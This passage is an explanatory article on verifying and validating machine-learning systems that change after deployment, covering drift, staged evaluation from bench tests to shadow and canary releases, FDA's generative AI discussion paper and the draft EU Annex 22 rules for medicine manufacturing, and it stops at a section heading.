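# Verification and validation of machine-learning systems that change after deployment

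## What verification and validation mean, and why changing systems strain them

Engineers verify and validate a system before they trust it with real work. Verification means checking that the system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in its intended setting. An infusion pump can pass verification by delivering every dose rate in its specification, but fail validation because nurses misread its display on a dark ward.

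Verification and validation developed around products that don't change on their own. Engineers test such a product, release it, and test it again when somebody edits it. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, and it can change without anyone editing its code. It may keep learning, its supplier may replace the underlying model, or the conditions its data reflects may change. Evaluation therefore has to continue for as long as the system is in use. Medicine has made the most progress in working out how to do this.

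### Two meanings of "validation"

Makers of medical software in the United States have long used the definitions in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In that guidance, verification is evidence that the output of one phase of development meets the requirements for that phase, so it happens phase by phase during development. The evidence can come from methods such as testing, code inspections and walkthroughs. Validation is "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence" that the specifications match users' needs and intended uses, and that the software can fulfil its requirements consistently. In February 2026, an international quality standard, ISO 13485, replaced most of the text of the regulation behind the guidance, but FDA regards the new requirements as substantially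 similar. Later FDA guidance supersedes only the 2002 document's section on production and quality-system software.

In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article in a systems-engineering reference work, Pullum writes that the high-level definitions of verification and validation still apply to machine learning and only the methods need to change. The international standards bodies are a little more guarded. In a draft technical specification that went back to its committee in October 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) wrote that *some* AI systems can be verified against specifications and *some* can be validated against users' needs.

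The term "validation" can also mislead, because people who train models use it differently from software engineers. In software engineering, it means an independent assessment of whether the system serves its users. In a footnote to *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) explain that model validation is the frequent evaluation of a model during training, by the team building it, to calibrate the training. Good results on a "validation dataset" therefore tend to overstate the model's performance, because the same data helped to choose the model.

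Official texts use both senses. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses the machine-learning sense. It defines "validation data" as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning it, and "testing data" as data for evaluating the system independently. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) uses the engineering sense and advises manufacturers to avoid the machine-learning sense in their submissions. A company that sells the same device in both markets therefore has to work with both senses.

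### Why fixed software can rest on one round of testing

One-off validation works for fixed software because the software has a written specification, repeatable behaviour and a suite of regression tests, and because people know when it has been edited and so when to test it again.

The specification comes first because every test depends on it. A test case needs an expected result fixed in advance, which FDA calls the key detail that permits an objective judgement of the actual result. When software behaves the same way each time, one test can cover many uses. Software does not wear out, and a manufacturer can easily check that thousands of copies match the original, so a result from one copy in March holds for the other copies in November.

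A regression test is a test the program has already passed, which the developer runs again after a change to compare the new result with the old. It is meant to catch damage in parts of the program that nobody meant to touch. Under FDA's guidance, the developer has to re-establish the software's validation status after any change, even a small one, by working out how far the change could reach and then running regression tests on the unchanged parts that it could affect.

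FDA had good reason to be strict about software changes. It analysed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the defect came from a change made after the software's initial production and distribution, even though only people could alter this software. The figures do not show that a change is riskier than a first release, because they leave out how many changes manufacturers made without trouble.

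None of this proves that the software is correct. FDA acknowledges that only the simplest programs can be tested exhaustively, and that a test finding no errors may have been superficial. But the confidence gained from testing lasts as long as the software and its conditions of use stay the same.

### What a learned model lacks even when it stands still

A model's *parameters* are the numbers set during training. A *static* model, also called frozen or locked, keeps the same parameters while in use. An *adaptive* model, also called dynamic or continuously learning, updates itself from new data while in use. A *version* is one exact combination of parameters, code, settings and supporting data.

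A static model usually keeps the repeatability of ordinary software, and its makers know when they edit it, but its specification falls short. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), which uses automated driving as its example, identifies missing requirements and design specifications, poor interpretability and poor robustness as characteristic of machine-learning models. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* points out that learned components are useful for exactly those concepts that are hard to specify, such as what counts as a pedestrian. If someone could write down the rule, a programmer could code it without training a model.

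The data take the place of the missing rule, and Ashmore and colleagues describe them as encoding the requirements. In their scheme, verification measures the model's performance on a separate set of examples against criteria that the developers derive from the system's requirements. This checks the model only against those examples and a target rate, and the examples may leave out a kind of pedestrian that matters.

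Expected results are also hard to define for machine learning. Pullum cites a survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka in which one of engineers' top answers about what makes machine learning hard to engineer was the lack of an "oracle", a way to define the right output for each input. They also named the impossibility of perfect accuracy and uncertainty about how a system will behave on untested inputs. If a model is expected to be wrong sometimes, a wrong answer on one test case is not in itself a defect. Testers instead judge the model by its error rate over many cases, which depends on the cases included. The test inputs therefore serve as a sample from some population, rather than as checks on a program's rules, as they would in ordinary software.

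Regression testing is weaker for machine-learning systems. A developer can always run an old test set on a new model, but can't first use the design documents to find the parts that a change could affect, because retraining on a few new examples may shift answers anywhere. Pullum's article includes an engineers' acronym for this difficulty, CACE, which stands for "change anything, change everything."

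Plenty of conventional software also has a poor specification, and FDA remarks that the real effort in testing lies in defining what to test. More effort would fix a poor specification for a payroll program, but probably no amount would produce a complete written definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) accept this limit for vehicles and drones in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They propose specifying the model's surroundings instead, through explicit interfaces, stated assumptions, and a monitor that hands control to a simpler, verified controller when the assumptions fail. A drone can hover or abort its landing, but the only safe fallback for a program that reads scans is to pass the scan to a person.

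### Four sources of change

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed model. After deployment, a model's behaviour can change in four ways, which differ in who can notice the change.

**The model learns in use.** This is an adaptive model in the strict sense. *Regulatory Frameworks for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software in China* (Han, Ceross and Bergmann, 2024) describes how such an algorithm keeps changing the relation between input and output, so the same input may get different answers before and after an update. Because nobody edits the model, the event that would prompt new testing never occurs. Partly for this reason, medical regulators have mostly kept such models out of use.

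**Someone replaces or retrains the model.** *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that developers regularly update commercial mammography models that already have regulatory clearance. This kind of change is the closest to an ordinary software edit, and conventional verification and validation handle it well, provided that the people who hold the test evidence hear of the change. They may not, because many products now run on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that a supplier often operates on its own machines. The supplier can replace that model without the product's maker changing any code.

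**The model stays fixed while its inputs or setting drift.** *Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. New scanners, for example, change the inputs. If pathologists change the criteria for a disease, the scans look the same but some of the correct answers change.

In one example, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran version 1.2 of Google's mammography system at 12 London breast screening sites without letting its output affect anyone's care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). The system recommends recalling a woman for more tests when its score for her scan is above a threshold. The team had set that threshold using scans from 2016, but ran the system in 2023. After about two weeks, the system's recall rates were 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared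 with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team then raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10% in the following period.

The model could still tell cancers from normal scans as well as before, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 on both the old and the new scans. But the threshold no longer fitted. When the team reset it, they created a new version, in the sense given above, without changing any of the model's parameters.

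Equipment may explain part of such a shift. In the same study's older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women whose scans came from a newer model of Hologic scanner and 6.3% of those whose scans came from an older one. Women were not randomly assigned to scanners, so differences between the women may explain some of the gap. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, processing settings and dose levels, so there are many opportunities for this sort of drift. The audit read the settings from file headers and did not measure their effect on an AI system's accuracy. Training data can also be unbalanced across equipment and software. In the dataset that *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes, one combination of software on an older Hologic model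 accounts for 45.8% of the studies.

A system's success can also change the environment it operates in. ISO/IEC gives the example of self-driving cars, which developers have tested on roads full of human drivers. As self-driving cars become more common, the traffic changes, and testers can hardly know in advance what the right result of a test should be.

**Prompts, memory or retrieved documents alter its behaviour.** Suppose a hospital uses an assistant built on a foundation model to draft discharge letters. The assistant relies on a standing instruction (the prompt), notes it saved in earlier sessions, and a searchable folder of clinical guidelines. Someone replaces a guideline on Monday, and on Tuesday the letters recommend a different dose. The model's parameters have not changed, so a log of model releases would not record the change. But the system is by definition a new version, because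 its supporting data have changed. Saved notes are even harder to track because the system writes them itself. The product as a whole behaves like an adaptive system, even though its model is static in the strict sense.

### Change, randomness and unpredictability

All four of these differ from randomness in the outputs. A language model typically draws each next word from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same version can answer the same question differently a second later, even though nothing about the system has changed. Sampling is only one of several causes of non-repeatable output. A tester can ask the same question two hundred times, record how often the answer is right, and rely on that figure as long as the version and the conditions stay the same. After a real change, the figure is out of date no matter how many times the tester asked the question.

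Under the usual definitions, as given by Han and colleagues, a locked algorithm gives exactly the same result for a given input, and its opposite learns continuously. A frozen language model that samples its words is neither, because it doesn't learn but can give different results for the same input.

"Dynamic" and "unpredictable" are likewise distinct properties. A classifier that resets its threshold on the first of each month, to flag whatever would have been the top tenth of last month's scores, is dynamic because its behaviour changes every month. It is also predictable, because anyone with the rule and last month's scores can work out the new threshold before it takes effect. The frozen language model is static but unpredictable from one answer to the next. "Unpredictable" can mean that a model's output varies by chance or that people don't know what the model will do. For example,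 an image classifier can be static and perfectly repeatable, yet people may not foresee that altering a few pixels will reverse its answer.

ISO/IEC notes that consistent behaviour is not always desirable in an AI system, because environments change. A model that stays fixed while its inputs change will behave consistently but make errors more and more often.

### What a test result is evidence for

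Test evidence supports a claim about one version of a system, one population of inputs and one use. If any of these changes, the evidence alone is no longer enough to support the claim.

| What happens | Do the parameters change? | Who is in a position to know? | What the old evidence no longer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns in use | Yes | Whoever logs its updates, if anyone does | The version |
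| Someone replaces or retrains the model | Yes | Whoever did it, though perhaps not the user | The version |
| Inputs or setting drift | No | Often nobody at first | The population, sometimes the use |
| Prompts, memory or documents change | No | Whoever edited them; for self-written memory, perhaps nobody | The version |
| Outputs vary at random | No | Anyone who repeats the question | Nothing, if the test repeated its questions enough |

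A validation result applies to only one use of a system. Kelly and colleagues list three ways to use an AI system in a screening service where two people normally read each scan. It can assist the readers, act as an independent reader, or decide whether each scan needs one reader or two. They evaluated it as an independent reader. The same version might do better or worse at sorting scans from the same women, and their results do not show which. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues point out that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that a machine with many parts behaves correctly as a whole.

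Evidence can stop covering a system after an update, even if the update improves the system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, notes that "A deployment claim can lapse without an obvious failure." Its list of changes that call for review includes recalibrated sensors, firmware updates and new users. It says a minor change may need only a few targeted tests rather than complete recertification, while a change in the robot's body or core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the system.

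Some researchers have therefore extended both terms to cover a system's whole period of service. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, uses "continuous verification" for checking that the deployment environment still satisfies the assumptions made in development, and "continuous validation" for checking that the model still achieves its goals. But *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) reports that most published work evaluates updates offline or in retrospect, and that methods for checking a model in real time after an update are still scarce.

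### A scan-reading example

Later calculations use an invented example in which a hospital uses a classifier to flag scans that may show a certain disease. The classifier processes 2,000 scans a month, of which 100 are true cases. At release, its *sensitivity* (the share of true cases it flags) and *specificity* (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged) are both 90%. The *label* (correct answer) for each scan arrives 30 days after the scan.

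The numbers in this example are round, and they make the problem easier than it is in breast screening. In the older data that Kelly and colleagues analysed, only 1.7% of the women had a cancer by the study's count, compared with 5% of the scans here, and the study followed the women for 39 months to identify those cases. The results also depended heavily on which cancers counted as true cases. Google's system had a sensitivity of 91.3% when the count included only cancers found at the original screening, but 54.1% when it also included those found between screenings or at the next one. The invented hospital doesn't have this difficulty because it has a single, settled definition of a true case.

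## The stages of evaluation, from bench tests to continued service

Before a version of a machine-learning system enters full use, its developers usually test it in stages, each closer to real conditions than the last. The cheap and harmless tests come first, so that a bad version fails before anyone depends on it. *Gates* separate the stages. These are decision points at which the team must produce specified evidence before the version moves on. Each gate needs an *acceptance criterion*, a threshold fixed before testing so that the team can't look at the result first and then decide it was good enough.

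Organisations name and divide the stages differently, and a low-risk product may skip some. A full sequence looks like this:

| Stage | What enters | Evidence gained | Needed to pass the gate | What sends the version back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench tests | A trained model and examples kept out of its training | Error rates, overall and by subgroup | Error rates within the limits | Too many errors, or errors concentrated in one group |
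| Integration tests | The model inside the complete product | Whether the parts work together | Correct handling of inputs, outputs and faults | Lost results, or answers that differ from the bench |
| Retrospective tests | The product and archived cases from the place of use | Error rates on local cases | The same limits, met on unselected cases | A gap between bench and local results |
| Shadow deployment | Live inputs, with the outputs hidden | Error rates on current cases | Stable running and acceptable errors | Outages, or an unexpected rate of alarms |
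| Canary release or supervised use | A few live cases, or outputs that a person checks first | Effects on staff and patients | No serious harm, and use as intended | Harm, misuse or overload |
| Full service | All live cases | Rare failures and slow changes | A periodic decision to continue | Results outside the limits |
| Re-entry after a change | The new version and a record of the change | Whether the old evidence still applies | A pass at every stage the change could affect | Failure at any of those stages |

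### From the bench to the archive

In a bench test, developers run the hypothetical hospital's classifier on labelled scans and count its errors. The test is quick, and they can include as many examples of a rare form of the disease as they can find. But the scans go straight into the model in the right format, so the test can't reveal faults in the rest of the product.

Integration tests check that the complete product fetches a scan, converts it, runs the model, applies the threshold and attaches the result to the right patient. They might reveal faults that retraining the model would not fix, such as the product shrinking large images before the model receives them, or reporting "no disease" when a scan fails to load.

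Retrospective tests use consecutive scans from the hospital's archive instead of examples the developers chose, so they include blurred scans and patients with implants. They also show what share of alarms is correct at the local frequency of disease. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If half the scans in the bench test were true cases, 90% of its alarms there would be correct. At the hospital, where 100 of 2,000 monthly scans are true cases, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only about a third would be correct. The developers could have calculated this without the test, but only if they knew how common the disease was at the hospital.

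Archived data is less useful if scanners or patients have changed since it was collected. It is also fixed, which is a problem when testing a system that holds conversations. The archived patient replied to what a doctor said, not to what the system would have said, so the recorded replies no longer fit after the first exchange.

### Live inputs without live consequences

In *shadow deployment*, also called silent deployment, the product runs on live inputs but the team hides its outputs from anyone who could act on them. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography system this way in London and found that its threshold was no longer suitable. Because nobody acted on the outputs, this caused no unnecessary recalls.

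Some of the evidence arrives quickly. The invented classifier should flag 14% of scans, or about 65 in its first week. If it flags 93 (20%), the team knows something is wrong before any labels arrive. Measuring accuracy takes longer. The hospital needs a month to collect 100 true cases and another 30 days for the last labels, so a gate that depends on sensitivity measured over a month can't be passed until two months after the start.

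Labels can also be misleading in a shadow run. If the system flags a scan that the doctors consider normal, nobody calls the patient back, and a real case may count as a false alarm for years. The invented hospital avoids this problem only because it gets a correct label for every scan. For conversational systems, a shadow run has the same limitation as a test on archived data, because a hidden chatbot can't affect what the patient types next.

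### Letting the outputs count

A *canary release* limits harm by giving the new version a small share of live use before the rest. In *supervised use*, the new version may handle every case, but a person checks each output before it takes effect. This protects patients only from the errors that the person notices.

Suppose the hospital runs a canary release, sending 5% of its scans to a new version with a fault that halves its sensitivity, from 90% to 45%. The fault would cause two or three extra missed cases a month, compared with 45 in full service. But a canary release is a poor way to measure accuracy, because it includes only five true cases a month. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would add only one missed case every two months. The hospital should measure accuracy in the shadow run and use the canary release to learn how people respond.

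The earlier stages do not test how people respond to the system. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, note that an interface's design can introduce new biases into clinical decisions, and that clinicians without special training may get little from a highly capable model. Even a classifier that performs exactly as expected produces 280 alarms a month, and someone needs time to deal with them.

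### Full service and the way back

Some failures are too rare to appear before full service. If a fault affects one scan in 5,000, a month of shadow deployment has about a two-in-three chance of missing it, but it will occur about five times a year in full service. Slow changes in patients or equipment also take time to appear.

Once a model is in full service, nothing forces the hospital to decide whether to stop using it, so the hospital has to schedule that decision. It might require someone to review the monitoring record every three months and decide whether the version stays in use. Rosenthal and colleagues observe that hospitals could update deployed models when monitoring finds a problem, but that there are few examples of this.

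After a change, a system should go back to the earliest stage whose evidence the change undermines. Retraining undermines the bench results, so the new version starts from the beginning. A new threshold leaves the model as it was, but the hospital has to recount errors on archived scans and probably run another shadow deployment. If someone replaces a guideline that a letter-writing assistant consults, the assistant needs integration tests and a fresh check of the letters that depend on the guideline. A new scanner makes the retrospective results out of date even though the version is unchanged. For changes that a manufacturer can foresee, it can agree on the tests with the regulator in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

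### How published schemes divide the work

Lekadir (2022), in a study for the European Parliament's science and technology panel, recommends four phases for evaluating medical AI. *Feasibility* is a small test in favourable conditions, and *capability* is a larger one in a controlled imitation of practice. *Effectiveness* tests the system in real clinical settings, and *durability* tests whether those results last. Treating durability as a phase makes continued service part of the evaluation. But the four phases don't distinguish between running a system in a real clinic with its outputs hidden and running it with its outputs in use, although the risk to patients is very different.

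Aviation has concentrated on the work before release. Engineers often draw development as a V. Requirements run down the left arm to the finished code, and tests run up the right arm, each matched to a level of requirements. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean turned the V into a W. Developers first prepare the data, train a model and verify it. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. The second verification is needed because conversion can change the model's answers, for example by storing each parameter with fewer digits. Ordinary integration testing may also catch such changes, but the W-shaped process requires a separate check. The process assumes that learning has finished before the aircraft flies, so it is of little use for an adaptive model.

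The US Defense Department has long distinguished developmental testing, which largely checks a system against its specification, from operational testing, in which typical users try it in realistic conditions. This roughly matches the distinction between verification and validation. The department's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems describes such testing as continuing through the system's life.

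The draft technical specification ISO/IEC 42119-3 is organised more by method than by stage, and covers formal proof, simulation and evaluation. A team could use it to choose a technique for a given stage, but would need another source for the order of the stages and the gates between them.

### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

All these schemes are easier to apply to a classifier than to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports the US regulator's concerns that medical devices using generative AI accept open-ended inputs, give variable outputs, perform several subtasks, and change when someone alters a prompt or a source of documents. In August 2026, FDA set out possible ways to evaluate these devices in *Considerations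 for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

FDA describes this discussion paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper does not propose any change of policy or address whether FDA has the legal powers it would need. Formal policy may take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from another law firm, points to the precedent of AI devices in general, for which FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance only years later. Meanwhile, FDA developed policy case by case and accepted the first PCCPs as early as 2020.

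FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. From least to most independent, a function can give information that doesn't direct the user, give information that directs an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act fully autonomously. The second is how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

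*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, gives some of FDA's examples of low and high risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, even though the device only supplies information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. In FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive, and sending everybody to an emergency department is also a harm.

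*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the medical-device standard ISO 14971, which considers the probability and severity of harm. As a device becomes more autonomous, fewer people can catch its errors, so a wrong output is more likely to do harm.

The grid would be more useful if FDA had attached requirements to it. As Covington points out, FDA says that the amount of evidence could increase with risk, but not how much it would expect in each region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, objected in its comment to FDA that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. It also warned that sharp jumps in the requirements would tempt manufacturers to design their products around the boundaries. Chatbots are especially hard to place, because a conversation can begin with general information and end with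 an instruction.

**Benchmarking and clinical confirmation.** Before release, FDA would evaluate a device somewhat as doctors are evaluated, with examinations followed by observation in practice. The examinations are *benchmarks*, reusable tests that need no patients. Innolitics lists ten proposed elements. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, expressing appropriate uncertainty, and staying within the device's intended scope. A device can fail on scope by answering questions it shouldn't or by refusing questions it should answer. Four elements concern clinical skill, including dose calculations and communication. Two concern whether performance holds up when someone rephrases a question and across groups of patients. The last applies to *agentic* devices, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

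The test would cover the final device as users receive it, not just the foundation model, so benchmarking would combine bench and integration testing. FDA also expects the people who judge the answers to be independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer, and would apply the same rule to a language model acting as judge. It warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data, may have become so easy that they no longer separate good models from bad ones, or may not represent the patients.

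*Clinical confirmation* then covers what benchmarks may miss. FDA lists five approaches, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. retrospective evaluation on real patient inputs;
2. shadow deployment;
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients;
4. clinicians' judgement of the device's performance on real cases;
5. a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

FDA would not require a prospective study of every device. Using actors is a sensible way to address the weakness of archives and shadow runs for conversational systems, since an actor can respond to whatever the device says. The list does not include a canary release as such, though a small prospective study in which the outputs affect care would serve some of the same purposes.

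Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, and she doubts whether the new terms will make things clearer.

Lenz's more serious objection is that FDA does not discuss how to write *design inputs* for generative devices, though it acknowledges that their outputs vary and that they may change continuously. Design inputs are the written requirements for a device, from which a manufacturer should derive its acceptance criteria. In her view, the question of how to write them arguably comes before those of risk and assessment.

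The objection is a good one. The ten elements help to decide what to examine, but not what result is good enough. For the assistant that drafts discharge letters, a requirement such as "drafts accurate letters" gives a tester nothing to count. A tester can check whether it "states the prescribed dose correctly in at least 999 letters out of 1,000", but somebody has to justify that figure and then write similar requirements for omissions, tone and invented diagnoses.

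According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), FDA suggests that the standard of comparison could be the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The panel would set a much higher threshold, because a panel that agrees on an answer will usually outperform one typical doctor. Either comparison also needs a defined task. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for tests of specific tasks, such as gathering relevant information or recognising when a case needs escalation, instead of claims about general "competency". Manufacturers could then at least write a requirement for each task.

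### Could monitoring stand in for evidence before release?

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift.

Innolitics strongly supports the exchange, and sells services to the companies that would benefit from it. It argues that a study before release measures one version on one population, months before launch, and that the cost of the study can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues after launch and can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics suggests running the device every night on synthetic test cases and comparing the outputs with expected answers.

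Such a nightly test could quickly detect that a supplier had replaced the underlying model, but it would not detect a change in the patients unless somebody changed the synthetic cases to match. Monitoring that depends on real outcomes detects a fault only after people have been exposed to it. Suppose the invented classifier reaches full service with a sensitivity of 80% instead of the expected 90%, and so misses ten extra cases a month. The hospital does not have all the labels for the first month until the end of the second, by which time the classifier has missed about 20 extra cases. A shadow deployment over the same two months would have produced the same evidence about accuracy without those misses.

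Delay can also harm patients if the classifier would have caught cases that doctors miss. The exchange therefore looks most reasonable where errors are mild or reversible, labels arrive quickly, and someone can withdraw the version at once, and least reasonable in the severe part of FDA's grid. Monitoring is a better substitute for evidence about rare faults and future drift than for evidence about basic accuracy, because no affordable study before release would reveal those faults or that drift.

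Lenz notes that FDA's guidance on benefits and risks already allows data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. She also observes that current quality rules are a poor fit, because a design change triggers verification after release and drift can occur without one.

The exchange also depends on someone doing the monitoring. FDA asked how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, and received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that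 the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. ATA Action, a telemedicine lobby group, also asked for manufacturers to be accountable, and for PCCPs and joint federal and state "sandboxes", according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026).

Manufacturers may not welcome all of this. Healthcare Dive reports that in an earlier consultation on how AI devices perform in real use, device companies urged FDA to use its existing rules instead of adding requirements, and industry groups opposed universal duties after release. Patients wanted stronger reporting. If FDA relaxed its requirements before release while the duties after release remained weak, patients would have less protection.

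### Dynamic deployment

Rosenthal and colleagues would go further and merge the trial with the deployment. They criticise what they call the linear model, in which developers train a model, freeze it, deploy it and then monitor it. They argue that this approach suits large language models badly because such models can keep learning from their users, their results depend on the users and the workflow as well as the parameters, and hospitals will soon run many interacting models that nobody can test in isolation.

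In their alternative, *dynamic deployment*, the system is trained before release and then continues to change in response to patients' outcomes, expert reviews, users' feedback and other signals. The changes might be to the parameters, the prompt, the interface, the supplier or staff training. The hospital evaluates the whole arrangement, including its users, by results such as readmissions within 30 days. It does not have to work out which part caused an improvement or a decline.

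Making every deployment a local trial is appealing partly because the present system produces so little evidence. Rosenthal and colleagues cite reviews that found only 86 randomised trials of machine-learning interventions worldwide by 2024, and no clinical validation data for more than 40% of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Hospitals would learn much more from local trials about how these systems perform.

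But dynamic deployment probably lacks a real gate for updates. The model still goes through research and development before anyone uses it, which serves as an initial gate. After that, Rosenthal and colleagues rely on continuous evaluation and set no acceptance criterion that an update must meet before it reaches patients. A rise in readmissions would be a reason to act, but it would show up only after the update had taken effect.

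If the scan-reading classifier updated itself every night, no version could pass a gate on its own clinical record. Each version would read about 67 scans, including three or four true cases, before the next version replaced it. The labels for those scans would arrive 30 days later, after about 30 more updates.

Rosenthal and colleagues answer the worry about novelty by pointing to adaptive clinical trials, which have existed for more than 30 years. In one design, continual reassessment, a statistical model learns from each patient's result and adjusts how the trial assigns the next patients. The precedent is only partial, because in a dynamic deployment the treatment itself changes. In the trial, only the assignments change and the drug stays the same, so results from early patients remain evidence about the treatment that later patients receive.

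A defender could reply that the trial tests the updating procedure, not any single version. Rosenthal and colleagues allow for a control group, and a trial that compared patients under a self-updating system with patients under ordinary care could show that the procedure did more good than harm during the trial. It would be weaker evidence about the following year, when the procedure will be learning from different patients and perhaps from a different supplier's model. Rosenthal and colleagues also accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in surgical robotics and in systems with no human involvement, and that image-based diagnosis has less to gain than unstructured work such as writing notes.

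A hospital could restore testing before release by letting a separate copy of the system learn while the version in use stays unchanged. At intervals, it would freeze the copy, test it in shadow mode (on live cases, without affecting care), and release it only if it met criteria set in advance. The hospital would keep much of the learning but give up immediate adaptation. Each version would stay in use long enough for the hospital to collect the labels needed to evaluate it.

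## Freezing a model or authorising its changes in advance

A hospital that periodically tests and releases a frozen copy of its system still needs a rule about what each release may change. European inspectors of medicine factories have proposed a strict rule for critical uses, under which the model must stay frozen and the company must treat every change to it as a new decision. Medical-device regulators in some countries can authorise a list of future changes along with the device, provided each change later passes a test fixed in advance.

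### The draft rule for medicine factories

Medicine manufacturers follow rules called good manufacturing practice (GMP). In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of inspectorates, put a draft annex to these rules on AI out for consultation. *Annex 22* covers machine-learning models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A camera system that rejects cracked vials would be an example.

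Under the draft, a company may use a model in a critical application only if the model is static and deterministic, so that identical inputs always give identical outputs. Models that learn in use "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and neither should models with probabilistic outputs. The draft therefore also excludes generative AI and large language models from these applications. A company may use them in non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

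That conclusion does not quite follow. A company can freeze a language model's parameters and set the model to always pick the most probable next word, which removes most of the variation in its answers. Such a model might come close to meeting both conditions, but the draft would still exclude it by name.

For the models it allows, PIC/S requires the company to first describe the inputs the model will receive, including rare ones, and divide them into subgroups, such as types of defect or factory sites. A process expert then sets the acceptance criteria, which the company approves before testing starts. Under the draft, these criteria can't allow the model to do worse than the process it takes over from. If human inspectors catch 97% of cracked vials, the model must catch at least 97%.

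The company must also keep its test data away from the people who build the model. It can collect the data after training ends, or set it aside before training begins and keep it in a single store that logs every access. A vial photographed for training generally can't reappear in the final test, even from another angle. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the model. In a company too small to separate the roles, they should do so only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data. The company also records how many times it has used each test set, which matters more with every new version because a team that keeps testing on the same vials gradually learns what works for them.

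After release, the company puts the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control. It must assess any change, including a change to the physical objects the model inspects, and either retest the model or justify not doing so. The company can therefore replace a frozen model with a separately trained and tested successor.

### What freezing secures

As with ordinary software, a company can check that a frozen model in use is still the one it tested. Because the model is deterministic, an investigator can also reproduce its decision on the image of a vial that later harmed a patient. The investigator could not do this with a model that had since learned from a million other vials, unless the company had saved every intermediate version.

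The factory around a frozen model keeps changing. The draft PIC/S annex therefore requires the company to monitor the model's performance regularly and to define metrics for drift in its inputs. One change the draft says monitoring should detect is a change in lighting. The European Commission also describes the annex as providing for continuous oversight.

An unchanged model can also fail when someone uses it in a new place. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool classified the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedure. Quality staff approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low. Its training data came from a sterile manufacturing site,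 but this site did packaging. When a report lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated the event low or at most medium, even though some of those events should have been rated high. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site missing from its training data.

Freezing the model would not have prevented this error, but testing each site as a separate subgroup would have, as would change control if the company had counted a new site as a change. Bhandari found the error by comparing months of results, which supports the draft's monitoring requirement but not its ban on learning.

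### The dispute over adaptive and probabilistic models

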